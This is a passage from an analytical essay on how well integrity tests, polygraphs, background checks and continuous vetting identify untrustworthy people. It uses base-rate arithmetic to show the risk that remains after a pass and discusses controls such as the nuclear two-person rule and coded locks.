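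Even so, people with bad scores do get into more recorded trouble. The relationship is modest, with a validity between 0.1 and 0.4 depending on the review. A chain that hires 5,000 clerks a year could gain from a cheap test even at the bottom of that range, but a correlation of this size leaves much unknown about any one person who scores well. The evidence on theft is weaker still, and the low estimate for it comes from the team most favorable to the tests.

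### Can applicants fake it?

Most applicants can guess the best answer to a question about stealing from an employer. Exaggerated answers distort the ranking only if some applicants exaggerate more than others, for example if some add thirty points to their scores and others, perhaps the most scrupulous, add none. An employer who hires from the top of the list will then get the applicants who lied most successfully along with the most honest ones.

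Results from real applicants suggest that faking does not ruin the tests. If it did, the tests should predict worse for applicants, who want the job, than for employees, who already have it. Ones and colleagues found that the tests predicted job performance better for applicants. For misconduct that other people recorded later, personality-based tests did about equally well in both groups (0.29 and 0.26). Overt tests did far better with applicants (0.39) than with employees (0.09), a difference the researchers couldn't explain.

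Overt test scores correlated with admitted misconduct at 0.46 among applicants, compared with the implausible 0.99 among employees. The researchers took this as a sign that applicants were less willing to admit misconduct, but concluded that faking, to whatever extent it happens, doesn't destroy the tests' validity.

That conclusion is reasonable for ordinary applicants, but it gives little assurance about a rare one who lies well and has a lot to hide. Suppose a test has a validity of 0.30 in a group of 1,000 applicants. If five of them, whose misconduct is three standard deviations worse than average, fake scores two standard deviations better than average, the validity falls only to about 0.26. Published studies differ by much more than that, so nobody would notice the drop, even though the five worst people in the group would all have passed.

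Overt tests can also give people lower scores after they become more honest. Someone who stole years ago and lied about it on a first test may later admit it on a second, and could well score lower as a result.

### The 1990 findings on false positives

The Office of Technology Assessment found five studies in which employers hired people whatever their scores and later recorded who was caught stealing, or something close to it. Test publishers ran all five. The largest had these results:

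| | Failed the test | Passed the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed for dishonesty | 75 | 16 | 91 |
| Not dismissed for dishonesty | 2,145 | 1,554 | 3,699 |
| Total | 2,220 | 1,570 | 3,790 |

The test had some predictive value. Of the people who failed it, 3.4 percent were later dismissed for dishonesty, compared with 1.0 percent of those who passed. But almost 97 percent of those who failed were never dismissed for dishonesty, and the employer would have turned them all away if it had used the test to hire.

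The raw correlation in this table is only 0.08, partly because there were so few dismissals and so many failures. Even if all 91 people dismissed had failed, the correlation would have been just 0.13. When an event is rare, the correlation can therefore be small even if the difference in risk is useful. Ones and colleagues adjusted many of their coefficients for this effect.

Across the five studies, employers never caught 73 to 97 percent of the people who failed the test. The 73 percent comes from a study of 61 people, only 11 of whom failed, so the higher figures are more trustworthy. Among those who passed, employers caught 0.4 to 6 percent. The agency concluded that the research was too weak to show that these tests reliably predict dishonesty at work, though it didn't think the research had disproved this either.

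Employers in these studies caught between 2 and 10 percent of their new staff stealing, but many more may have stolen undetected. Some of the people who failed the test were surely thieves who were never caught, so the true share of false positives is lower than the table suggests, by an unknown amount.

The testing industry objected quickly. Jones, Arnold and Harris (1990), in *Integrity Testing*, warned that the assessment might mislead businesses and state legislatures. Ones and colleagues called it "short and somewhat superficial" and argued that dropping the test would lead to more mistakes. An employer with 100 applicants and 20 jobs will reject 80 people, most of them honest, whether or not it uses a test. If the test has any validity, the 20 people hired will be a little more honest than 20 chosen at random.

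This is correct, and it's a good answer for employers but a weaker one for applicants. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that an honest person who interviews badly at one store may do better at the next, but a consistent test may reject that person everywhere. "Dishonest" is also a much worse label than "not quite what we're looking for". *"Integrity testing" for personnel selection* (1993) argues that the tests wrongly flag too many people even on charitable assumptions.

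### Police officers

Cashiers have little power over anyone. Ones and colleagues found that integrity tests predicted misconduct better in complex jobs (a validity of 0.68) than in simple jobs (0.43), and suggested that people in complex jobs may have less supervision and more chances to misbehave. But the higher figure is based on only 2,246 people, and the researchers called their explanation speculative. Police officers are a better comparison than cashiers because they carry weapons, often work out of sight of their superiors, and can usually expect a court to believe them.

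Many American police departments give applicants a psychological examination, often including the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), which psychologists designed to identify mental illness in patients. The Office of Technology Assessment also describes a test made specifically for police applicants. One item is an admission of having taken money from an employer, and one scale covers trouble with the law. Researchers checked the test against turnover, absences, lateness and disciplinary action. Its developer denied that it was an integrity test, mainly because nobody had checked it against theft. Lateness is easy to count, but it's a poor proxy for the conduct a department most needs to predict, such as beating a suspect or planting evidence.

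Studies of police misconduct often compare officers whom a department has disciplined with colleagues who have clean records. They have found that the groups differ in average scores on personality scales such as responsibility and self-control, but that their scores overlap a lot. This design can make a test look more useful than it is. If a test classifies 65 percent of each group correctly, then in a study with equal numbers of disciplined and undisciplined officers, 65 percent of those it flags will be disciplined officers. In a department that disciplines 3 percent of its officers, only about 5 percent of those it flags will be.

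Disciplinary records are a weak measure of dishonest conduct, because whether a police officer has one depends on where they patrol, whether anyone believes the people who complain, and whether colleagues report what they see. But range restriction may make the tests look less predictive than they are, since departments have usually already rejected the applicants with the worst scores.

### Priests

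Catholic priests had a kind of power that is even harder to supervise, and many people trusted them completely. After the abuse scandals, the US bishops commissioned researchers at John Jay College of Criminal Justice to study the causes. *The Causes and Context of Sexual Abuse of Minors by Catholic Priests* (Terry, Smith and colleagues, 2011) examined psychological tests, clinical files, sexual histories and the Church's handling of complaints over six decades.

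Karen Terry, who led the John Jay College research on clergy abuse, said that the data could not distinguish priest candidates who would later abuse children from those who would not. This included data on psychological tests, intelligence, developmental and sexual history, and experience in the priesthood, according to the U.S. Conference of Catholic Bishops' announcement, *John Jay College Reports No Single Cause, Predictor of Clergy Abuse*.

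The finding was convenient for the bishops because it implied that seminaries could not have identified abusers through testing. But the researchers also examined how Church leaders had failed to respond to abuse, so they weren't simply defending their client. A more serious limitation is that some of the test data came from clinical files. If the comparison priests were also patients, abusers would have been harder to distinguish from them than from healthy candidates. General tests of personality and mental illness may also miss a risk that a more specific test could detect.

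Even so, this is probably the closest of these cases to a position of extreme trust. The Church had years to observe its candidates in the seminary, and the abuse happened later, in private, to children who often said nothing for decades. The researchers compared the Church with police forces and discussed the authority, isolation and lack of supervision in priests' work. A test given to a seminarian can't measure how he will respond to conditions he hasn't yet experienced.

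Terry associated the continued low levels of abuse in recent years with changes in seminary training, which had come to include more preparation for the personal side of a priest's life. Better training may well have helped, but dioceses were also changing how they handled accusations during the same period, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the seminaries.

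## How much does a passed test tell us about one person?

Every screening method described so far makes mistakes, so someone who passes may still be dangerous. How likely that is depends on the test's accuracy and on the base rate, which is the share of candidates who are dangerous.

### The risk that remains after a pass

Let b be the base rate of dangerous people among those taking a test. Let m be the share of dangerous people the test misses, and s the share of safe people it passes. Dangerous people who pass then make up b × m of the whole group, and safe people who pass make up (1 − b) × s. So the chance that someone who passed is dangerous is

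b × m / (b × m + (1 − b) × s)

This is Bayes' rule. The test's contribution is easier to see with odds, the number of dangerous people for each safe one:

odds after a pass = odds before the test × m / s

If a test misses 20 percent of dangerous people and passes 84 percent of safe ones, m/s is about 0.24, so a pass cuts the odds that someone is dangerous to roughly a quarter of what they were. Someone who was quite likely to be dangerous before the test is still a serious worry after passing it.

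The polygraph, or lie detector, records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. When the US Energy Department was using it to look for spies in its weapons laboratories, a committee of scientists reviewed the evidence. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) includes a worked example with 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. Examiners can set a "suspicious" threshold, so that fairly weak signs of deception count as failing, or a "friendly" one, so that only strong signs do. The last row of this table follows from the committee's figures:

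| | Suspicious threshold | Friendly threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who passed is a spy | 1 in 4,197 | 1 in 1,245 |

Before the test, each employee had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy. A pass at the suspicious threshold cuts this to about 1 in 4,200, but the agency has to put about 200 loyal employees under suspicion for every spy it catches. The friendly threshold clears nearly all the loyal employees, but it also lets 8 of the 10 spies through, so a pass hardly changes the risk. The friendly test's 99.5 percent accuracy is a poor measure of its usefulness, because passing everyone without testing them would be 99.9 percent accurate.

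Neither kind of pass brings the risk below 1 in 10,000, the example limit used earlier. The average clearance holder's risk may well be below that limit, but only because so few people spy.

### How accurate are polygraphs?

The committee assumed its imaginary polygraph was more accurate than it expected real ones to be. It measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen liar looks more deceptive on the test than a randomly chosen truthful person, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. The example assumes 0.90. The National Research Council found a median of 0.86 across 52 sets of laboratory data, covering 3,099 examinations, and 0.89 across seven sets from real investigations.

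The committee thought these figures were too high. In laboratory studies, volunteers typically lied about mock crimes and had little to lose. In field studies, researchers often knew who was guilty only because someone had confessed. A suspect who fails a polygraph may confess under the questioning that follows, and the case then counts as a success for the polygraph. A guilty suspect who passes may never confess, in which case the error is missing from the data.

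Hardly any of the studies dealt with screening, which is harder than investigating a specific incident. An examiner investigating a theft can ask about one file on one day, while an examiner screening employees has to ask whether they have ever revealed secrets to an unauthorized person. An honest employee may wonder whether a remark to a spouse counts. A National Research Council committee heard that 85 of the first 2,000 people tested at the Energy Department gave suspicious readings, and that examiners cleared all of them after they admitted something minor. Some officials took this as proof of high accuracy. But the committee had also heard many times that almost everyone with a clearance has committed some minor infraction, so examiners might have gotten similar admissions from the people who passed by pressing them as hard.

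The committee found only one study of real screening, covering 769 tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport. The accuracy index was 0.81, but the questions covered things like bankruptcies and recent marijuana use, and the study did not meet the committee's quality standards. At an accuracy of 0.80, catching 8 of the 10 spies would mean flagging at least 3,616 loyal employees. Someone who passed would still have about a 1 in 3,200 chance of being a spy.

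Agencies flag far fewer people than that. The Defense Department reported 8,784 counterintelligence polygraphs, of which 290, or 3 percent, produced suspicious readings or useful information. The National Research Council calculated that a test with an accuracy of 0.80 that flags 3 percent of people would catch a quarter of the serious violators. After the FBI discovered that its agent Robert Hanssen was a spy, it tested about 700 of its staff, and less than 1 percent had results it couldn't resolve. A test of the same 0.80 accuracy that flags 1 percent of people would catch 13 percent of violators.

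A National Research Council committee concluded that polygraphs are not accurate enough to justify relying on them to screen federal employees. It also found that polygraph tests about a specific incident can detect lying at rates well above chance, at least in people who haven't learned how to beat them. The committee thought screening might deter some spies and get others to confess, but it found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a polygraph than with an inert machine they believe is one.

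The committee worried most that officials would trust a pass too much. In several agencies it found a widespread belief that passing "cleared" a person of suspicion. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed polygraphs while spying for Moscow. According to *Trump & Co's Polygraph Pandemonium* (2025), an opinion article, a senator visited Ames in jail and asked how he had done it, and Ames answered, "they don't work." As a convicted spy, Ames isn't a neutral witness, but even a test that catches 80 percent of spies would pass one in five of them.

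Later research seems to have changed little. According to a 2025 opinion piece in Defense One, a 2004 review by the American Psychological Association and assessments published in 2019 reached the same conclusion as the committee, summarized in the piece as the polygraph being more theater than fact. That is harsher than what the committee wrote about specific incidents, but it fairly describes how little evidence there is for screening.

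In October 2006 the Energy Department stopped using polygraphs to screen applicants and employees without a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2007). Other agencies have recently expanded their use of polygraphs, mostly to find people who talk to the press. Michigan Public's *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers* (2025) names the FBI and the Departments of Homeland Security and Defense. The Philadelphia Inquirer (October 2025) reported that the Pentagon planned random polygraph tests at its headquarters, along with nondisclosure agreements for more than 5,000 people.

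In September 2026, CBS News reported in *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* that examiners had polygraphed several dozen people, including some of the most senior US officers, after details of weapons stockpiles reached the media. Two sources said nobody failed the questions about leaking.

The committee's example helps interpret that result. Suppose examiners test 40 people who are all truthful. The chance that all 40 pass is only about 1 in 1,000 at the suspicious threshold, but about 85 percent at the friendly one. If one of the 40 were lying, the chance at the friendly threshold would still be about 69 percent. So unless the examiners explained away some early failures, they were probably using something like the friendly threshold, and the clean result is weak evidence that nobody in the group leaked. Questions about a particular leak should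 work better than general screening questions, so the real test may have been somewhat more informative than the example suggests.

### When the failing is common

Spying is rare, but other failings may not be. Nobody knows, for example, what share of people would abuse great power if no one could stop them. Suppose it's 20 percent, an invented figure, and that a test for it has exactly the error rates in the committee's example. Among 10,000 people, 2,000 now have the failing:

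| | Suspicious threshold | Friendly threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People with the failing who pass | 400 | 1,600 |
| People without it who pass | 6,720 | 7,969 |
| Chance that someone who passed has it | 5.6% (1 in 18) | 16.7% (1 in 6) |

When 20 percent of people have the flaw being tested for, a failed result from the same test is much more likely to be correct than it was for spying. Over half the people who fail at the suspicious threshold have the flaw. But someone who passes at that threshold still has a 1 in 18 chance of having it, compared with 1 in 4,200 for spying. To reduce a 20 percent risk to below 1 in 10,000 while still passing 84 percent of people without the flaw, a test could miss no more than about 1 in 3,000 of those who have it. The committee's hypothetical polygraph misses 1 in 5, even though its assumed accuracy is already unrealistically high.

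This makes a pass hard to interpret when nobody knows the base rate. If a candidate for an unprecedented position passes the suspicious version of this test, the remaining risk could be 1 in 18 or 1 in 4,200, and nobody can tell which from the result.

### Choosing the highest scorer

An institution that needs only one person could test a million people and take the one with the best score, which is better than accepting anyone who passes.

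We can measure both test scores and true trustworthiness in standard deviations from the average. If both follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average, and about one in 44 is more than two above it. If the correlation between the two is r, a person's expected trustworthiness is r times their test score, and their actual trustworthiness varies around that figure with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²).

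The best of a million scores is typically about 4.9 standard deviations above average. Using the 2012 review's estimate of how well integrity tests predict misconduct of all kinds, r = 0.32, the top scorer's expected standing is 0.32 × 4.9, or about 1.6 standard deviations above average, with a spread of √(1 − 0.32²), or about 0.95. For a person chosen at random, the expected standing is 0 and the spread is 1. Selection therefore raises the expected standing a good deal but hardly reduces the uncertainty about where this person really stands.

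An expected standing of 1.6 is good, but roughly 58,000 of the million applicants would be better than that. The top scorer is almost certainly not the most trustworthy person in the group, and there is about a 5 percent chance that they are below average. If r is only 0.15, the same review's estimate for misconduct in employers' records, the results are worse:

| The best scorer in a million | r = 0.32 | r = 0.15 |
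|---|---|---|
| Expected true standing | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Chance of being below average | 5% | 23% |
| Chance of being in the worst fifth | 1 in 180 | 1 in 18 |
| Chance of being in the worst thousandth | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 18,000 |

A bigger pool adds surprisingly little. If the institution tested all eight billion people alive, the best score would be about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean, and at r = 0.32 the top scorer's expected standing would be about 2 standard deviations above it.

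If only the worst person in a thousand is dangerous, choosing the top scorer gets the risk well below 1 in 10,000, even with the weaker test. But this estimate, in the bottom row, depends more heavily than the others on assumptions that nobody has checked. It assumes that the straight-line relationship between scores and trustworthiness continues all the way up, that the spread around the line is the same at every score, and that the bell curve holds far out in both tails. A study of 5,000 people would include about one with a score above 3.5, so it can't show what people who score 4.9 are like.

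Many questionnaires also have a maximum score, which a lot of people may reach. If 1 percent of a million applicants get every answer right, 10,000 people tie for first and the institution has to choose among them some other way. At r = 0.32, the chosen person's expected standing is only about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and the chance that they are below average is nearly one in five.

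Faking is a worse problem. Suppose that 1,000 of the million applicants are skilled liars who score two standard deviations higher, on average, than everyone else. An employer who hires the top tenth hires about 760 liars among 100,000 people, or less than 1 percent. An institution that takes only the top scorer picks a liar about four times in five, because liars are most concentrated among the very highest scores. As in the earlier faking example, the liars would barely change the test's validity, so researchers would probably not notice them in advance.

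Real liars might be rarer or less skilled than this, and an institution could examine its finalists more closely. But the more strictly it selects on a score, the more who it picks depends on whatever produces extreme scores, which may not be trustworthiness.

### Combining several tests

If one test isn't good enough, it is natural to use more. The National Research Council describes two ways to do this, both familiar from medicine.

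In serial testing, only people who fail the first test take the second. This clears many of the innocent people who failed, and it's cheap. But it can't catch the two spies who passed the first test, because they never take the second. Polygraph screening mostly works this way, since agencies don't normally do any further investigation of people who pass.

In parallel testing, everyone takes every test and has to pass them all. This reduces the risk that someone who passes is a spy. If the tests make their mistakes independently, two tests that each miss 20 percent of spies would together miss 4 percent, and three would miss 0.8 percent.

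Tests of the same person rarely make independent mistakes, though. Suppose that one of the ten spies is so calm under questioning that he passes every time, while each test catches eight of the other nine on average. A single test still catches eight spies out of ten, so a study of that test would give the same result as before. The difference appears only when the agency adds more tests:

| Number of tests | Loyal employees who pass all | Risk after passing all, independent mistakes | Risk after passing all, one spy always passes |
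|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,392 | 1 in 4,200 | 1 in 4,200 |
| 2 | 7,050 | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 6,300 |
| 3 | 5,922 | 1 in 74,000 | 1 in 5,900 |
| 6 | 3,510 | 1 in 5.5 million | 1 in 3,500 |

In the last column, someone who passes six tests is more likely to be a spy than someone who passes one. After the second test, the calm spy is almost the only one left to catch, but each further test still removes about 16 percent of the remaining loyal employees, so he makes up a growing share of those who pass. This assumes that the tests' mistakes about loyal people are independent. If the same nervous employees fail every time, the risk levels off above zero instead of rising.

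Averaging scores runs into a similar limit. If k tests each have validity r, and the scores on any two of them correlate at c, then the validity of the average is

r × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × c)

Suppose r is 0.32. If the tests have nothing in common except the trait they measure, their scores correlate at only r², or about 0.10, and combining ten tests raises validity from 0.32 to 0.73. But if the scores correlate at 0.5, ten tests reach only 0.43, and no number of tests can exceed r/√c, which is 0.45. Under the same bell-curve assumptions as before, the top scorer among a million people on a combination that reached this ceiling would still have about a 1 in 3,300 chance of being in the worst fifth. If r is 0.15 and the scores still correlate at 0.5, the ceiling is 0.21 and the chance is about 1 in 37.

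Different vetting methods are likely to miss many of the same problems. A questionnaire, an interview and a polygraph all depend on what the candidate chooses to say, so a candidate who deceives one is more likely to deceive the others. References come from people who have mostly seen the candidate when behaving well was in the candidate's interest. Records and covert observation don't depend on the candidate's own account, so adding one of them to a questionnaire probably helps more than adding a second questionnaire. But all of these methods assess candidates before they get the job, so they could all give the wrong result if the job changes people.

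The committee found no study that measured how much a polygraph adds to background checks and other methods, and no serious research on combining them. Security officials in several agencies said the polygraph was far more useful than background checks. They may be right, but the reason could be that frightened people admit things.

The best combination of tests would also be hard to work out from data. Statistical methods for combining medical tests typically need several hundred confirmed cases of the disease and several hundred healthy people for comparison. Herbig's database has only 209 American spies, and they didn't all take the same tests. With so few cases, a formula that fits the known spies could easily fail on the next one.

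### Choosing many people and choosing one

Even so, a test can be far from perfect and still be worth using. Suppose an air force has 10,000 applicants for 1,000 posts, and the worst fifth of applicants would make bad officers. If it chooses at random, about 200 of its new officers will be bad. If it takes the top tenth on a test with a validity of 0.32, about 70 will be. With a validity of 0.15, about 130 will be. A questionnaire that costs a few dollars and keeps out 70 to 130 bad officers is well worth buying, and it is a mistake to dismiss one because its validity is only 0.15.

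This argument is right, and part of it applies to choosing one person. An institution that has to pick one should use the test, because in the earlier example it cuts the chance of picking someone from the worst fifth from 1 in 5 to about 1 in 180, if the assumptions hold. But the air force also benefits from having many officers, and that advantage disappears when there is only one.

With 1,000 officers, the number of bad ones is fairly predictable. If each independently has a 7 percent chance of being bad, the total will nearly always be between 55 and 90, and the air force can plan for that. Its losses are roughly proportional to the number of bad officers, so cutting that number by two-thirds cuts the losses by about two-thirds.

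If an institution chooses only one person and chooses badly, everything it has entrusted to them is at risk. The risk that remains after screening therefore matters most, and even a large relative reduction may not be enough. Nobody should board a plane with a 1 in 180 chance of crashing, even though it is far safer than one with a 1 in 5 chance.

After a few years, the air force will also know whether the number of officers who turned out badly is closer to 70 or 200, at least counting those it caught, and it can change the test before it hires the next thousand. An institution that chooses once learns only how that one person behaved, and if they behaved badly, it may not get to choose again.

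## What do institutions rely on when vetting misses someone?

An air force that chooses a thousand officers expects some to be bad choices, so it arranges the work to limit what any one officer can do. Nuclear forces use several such arrangements, and each addresses a somewhat different vetting mistake.

### The two-person rule

Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or carry out a critical step alone. Both people have to know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. If screening misses a saboteur, the rule still offers protection because his partner probably isn't a saboteur too.

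Suppose that one officer in 1,000 would misuse a missile given the chance, and that misuse takes both members of a two-person crew. If one officer's willingness doesn't depend on the other's, the chance that both are willing is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. By comparison, passing the National Research Council's hypothetical polygraph test reduced the risk only to about a quarter of its earlier level.

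But two officers on a crew share a base, a commander and often a circle of friends. Suppose 1 percent of crews are in some kind of trouble, perhaps because a brutal commander has turned both members against the Air Force, and each member of those crews therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of being willing. If the chance for officers elsewhere is about 1 in 2,000, the average is still one in 1,000, so a researcher who studied officers one at a time would see no difference. But the chance that both members of a crew are willing is now about 1 in 40,000, and nearly all of that comes from the troubled crews.

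Officers can also recruit each other, which makes things worse:

| Arrangement (invented figures) | Chance of misuse |
|---|---|
| One officer alone | 1 in 1,000 |
| Two independent officers | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two officers, with 1 percent of crews under shared pressure | 1 in 40,000 |
| Two officers, where a willing one persuades the other one time in ten | 1 in 5,000 |
| Two officers, where a willing one always persuades the other | 1 in 500 |

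In the last row, two officers are twice as dangerous as one, because either of them could start it.

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes a bank in Northern Ireland whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. In 2004 thieves kidnapped the families of two managers, who then helped them take £26 million. Prosecutors later charged one of the managers with being part of the plot, but a court acquitted him. The two-manager rule didn't prevent the theft, and better vetting wouldn't have prevented it either if the managers acted only to save their families.

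About 10 percent of the insider crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite involved conspiracies. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold weapons-usable material, no respondent rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat. An air force can make collusion harder by often changing who is paired with whom, but people who barely know each other may be worse at noticing when a partner is acting strangely.

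### Coded locks and divided authority

Many American nuclear weapons have a coded lock, called a permissive action link, that prevents anyone from arming the weapon without the right code. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, first to weapons in Europe. The crew doesn't have the code until a higher command sends it, so the lock works even if vetting was wrong about every member of the crew.

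A code lock on a nuclear weapon fails if the code leaks, someone with enough technical knowledge gets around it, or the people in charge defeat it because they find it a nuisance. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that for years the Air Force had set the unlocking code for Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would slow down a launch. The Air Force denied it. Whoever is right, the temptation to weaken these locks is real, because they could delay an authorized launch.

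Physical safeguards can also be weaker than their users believe. Bunn and Sagan cite a test of 120 types of tamper-indicating seal, which are meant to show whether anyone has opened a container. The testers defeated all 120, in about five minutes on average, and the usual inspections did not detect the tampering. Seals are much simpler than weapon locks, so this doesn't show that the locks are weak, but it is a good reason to have somebody try to break them.

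Governments also divide authority, so that no single office has everything it needs to use a weapon. In the United States, the president gives the order, a military headquarters turns it into a coded message, and crews check the message before they act. A dangerous person at the headquarters or on a crew can't carry out all three steps alone. But each office may assume another is doing the checking. Before Major Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009, two FBI-led task forces knew he had been exchanging emails with a foreign extremist. According to Bunn and Sagan, each thought the other was monitoring his messages, and neither was.

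### Reporting and removal

Reporting by colleagues can catch people who became a risk only after they were vetted, and people whose problems never reached an official file. The Bangor and Malmstrom cases showed how easily such reporting fails, and Hasan's colleagues had far more evidence of a problem. Over several years he told fellow officers and supervisors that suicide bombing was justified, yet all of his formal evaluations were positive. Removing an officer took a lot of time and paperwork, the Army was short of psychiatrists, and some officers worried that acting against a Muslim colleague would look like discrimination. He was also about to transfer, so his superiors could leave the problem to the next base.

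Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008. He called non-Muslim coworkers infidels and told members of his union to look out "if a holy war comes". The rules required workers to report suspicious behavior, but apparently none of them reported his remarks. Yemen arrested him in 2010 over alleged links to al-Qaeda. *Continuing Assessment of Cleared Personnel in the Military Services* (Bosshardt, DuBois and Crawford, 1991) had already found from the literature that supervisors and commanders were reporting too little.

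Bunn and Sagan also cite a study of insider computer sabotage in which 97 percent of the saboteurs had worried supervisors or coworkers beforehand. As with the files on caught spies, the figure would be of little use for identifying saboteurs if half of all harmless employees had also worried someone.

Removal from duty is the last safeguard, and it works only if the institution acts on what it knows. *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns* (Newhouse, 2026) covers an inspector general's report that found the government hadn't done so. The Department of Homeland Security disputes any suggestion that these employees went for years without proper vetting.

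Removal can also provoke the harm it is meant to prevent. In the same study of computer sabotage, 92 percent of cases followed a bad event at work, such as a firing, a demotion or a dispute. An employer who intends to remove someone should probably cut off their access before telling them. That is unpleasant for the many people who would never have done harm, and it may make their colleagues less willing to report the next case.

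### Overreliance on background checks

Bunn and Sagan warn that background checks often miss signs of trouble, and that people who were trustworthy when they were hired can change or come under pressure. Yet they found a "remarkably widespread" belief that people who have passed a check won't become insider threats. Leonid Smirnov was a trusted, longtime employee of a Russian nuclear plant when he stole 1.5 kilograms of weapons-usable uranium in 1992. Two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards assassinated her in 1984. One was her personal favorite, and she had overruled officials who wanted to move Sikh guards to the outer perimeter after her government's attack on Sikh separatists.

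Managers in organizations that screen their staff carefully may be especially prone to believing that betrayal only happens elsewhere. Intelligence agencies and nuclear organizations often tell their people that they are an elite, which can encourage this belief. Casinos and diamond mines, by contrast, expect some of their workers to steal and plan for it. Insiders also learn how the safeguards work. The FBI spy Robert Hanssen searched the bureau's database for his own name to check whether he was under investigation, and avoided job moves that would have required a polygraph.

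Bunn and Sagan chose these cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases can't show how often background checks fail. But a handful of bad failures by trusted people is enough to support their main recommendation, which is to protect against insiders even when a manager believes that every employee is trustworthy.

### Continuous evaluation

If approved people can go bad later, it makes sense to keep checking them. Continuous evaluation, which the US government now calls continuous vetting, uses computers to do this. An early version that PERSEREC developed could search more than 40 government and commercial databases for warning signs such as arrests, debts or unexplained wealth.

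The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most federal background investigations, now runs the main system. DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* lists checks on terrorism, foreign travel, financial activity, crime, credit, public records and eligibility. A new arrest, for example, would produce an alert. If staff decide the alert is valid and serious enough to pursue, investigators gather the facts. The agency may help the person deal with the problem, or suspend or revoke the clearance.

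By the spring of 2026 the system covered 78 percent of the workforce that the government vets, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. The council, which oversees the reform, had already enrolled people in national security jobs. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reports that about 948,000 contractor employees are enrolled, roughly a quarter of the total. That implies a total of nearly 4 million people. At the end of June 2026 the agency stopped offering the old periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions.

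The Performance Accountability Council's report for late 2025 said the system produced about 1.13 new actionable alerts per 100 enrolled people each quarter. It also cited an estimate that problems now come to light three years earlier in high-risk jobs and seven years earlier in moderate-risk ones. Continuous automated checks are certain to find some problems sooner. If the government reinvestigates people every six years, a problem that starts at a random time waits three years on average for the next review, so the estimate for high-risk jobs is about what the change in timing alone would produce.

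The alerts are also hard to keep up with. *Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), a GAO director's testimony to Congress, reports that alerts needing review rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to over 100,000 by the spring of 2025. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* (Jones), a job-board article, estimates from the Performance Accountability Council's unlabeled charts that they peaked near 125,000 that summer and fell to about 50,000 in the last quarter of the year. A drop that steep in one quarter probably reflects how the system sorts or counts alerts more than how people behave. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* show the backlog of alerts awaiting further investigation growing from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026. ExecutiveGov reports complaints that unresolved alerts have kept some employees from moving to new jobs. The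 council rates the government's progress on managing risk as "Poor".

The data on continuous vetting also have problems. When GAO checked seven agencies' figures for one quarter of 2024, 86 percent were inaccurate or incomplete. The council's quarterly figures include the number of alerts but not how many people lost access because of them.

Continuous evaluation is probably much better at catching drunk driving and unpaid debts than at catching spies. At 1.13 alerts per 100 people per quarter, every million people enrolled produce about 45,000 alerts a year. At the rate in Herbig's database, a million cleared people include about one known case of espionage a year. So even if every spy set off an alert, reviewers would handle about 45,000 alerts for each spy, and many spies might not set one off. Computers can look for unexplained money, but according to PERSEREC, 80 percent of the American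 spies who began between 1990 and 2007 received no payment. Nathan Laatsch, the intelligence employee whose motive seems to have been political, might have left nothing in a credit report.

### Why has there been no unauthorized detonation?

As far as anyone outside the governments concerned knows, nobody has ever set off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Locks, the two-person rule and other safeguards were in place for most of the nuclear era, so they may also explain this record, which is often taken as evidence that the people who handle the weapons are well chosen.

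Suppose controls other than vetting stop 999 attempts in 1,000. If vetting is excellent and only one person has ever tried, the chance of a clean record is 99.9 percent. If vetting is poor and 20 people have tried, it's still 98 percent. A clean record is almost equally likely in both cases, so it's very weak evidence of good vetting. If there were no other controls and each attempt had an even chance of success, 20 attempts would leave a clean record only about one time in a million, so a clean record would be excellent evidence that attempts were rare.

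The 1950s are a little more informative. By the end of that decade the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons but neither the PRP nor coded locks, and there was no unauthorized detonation then either. This suggests that very few people want to cause one, but it isn't evidence that the PRP works. A count of attempts stopped by the other controls would be far better evidence, but if any government has one, it has good reasons to keep it secret.

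### The president

The US president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's agreement, including the defense secretary's. Officers are supposed to refuse an illegal order, but a crew in a launch center can check only whether the order is authentic, and an authentic order can come from a president who is drunk or delusional. The Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) doesn't cover the president, and presidents get access to secrets by being elected, without a background investigation.

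In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer who had flown in Vietnam, asked during missile launch training how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course, and a board recommended discharging him for failing to show acceptable leadership. Hering said he wasn't refusing to follow orders and only wanted to know what safeguards existed at the top of the chain of command. The Air Force replied that a launch officer didn't need to know. He lost his appeal and left the service.

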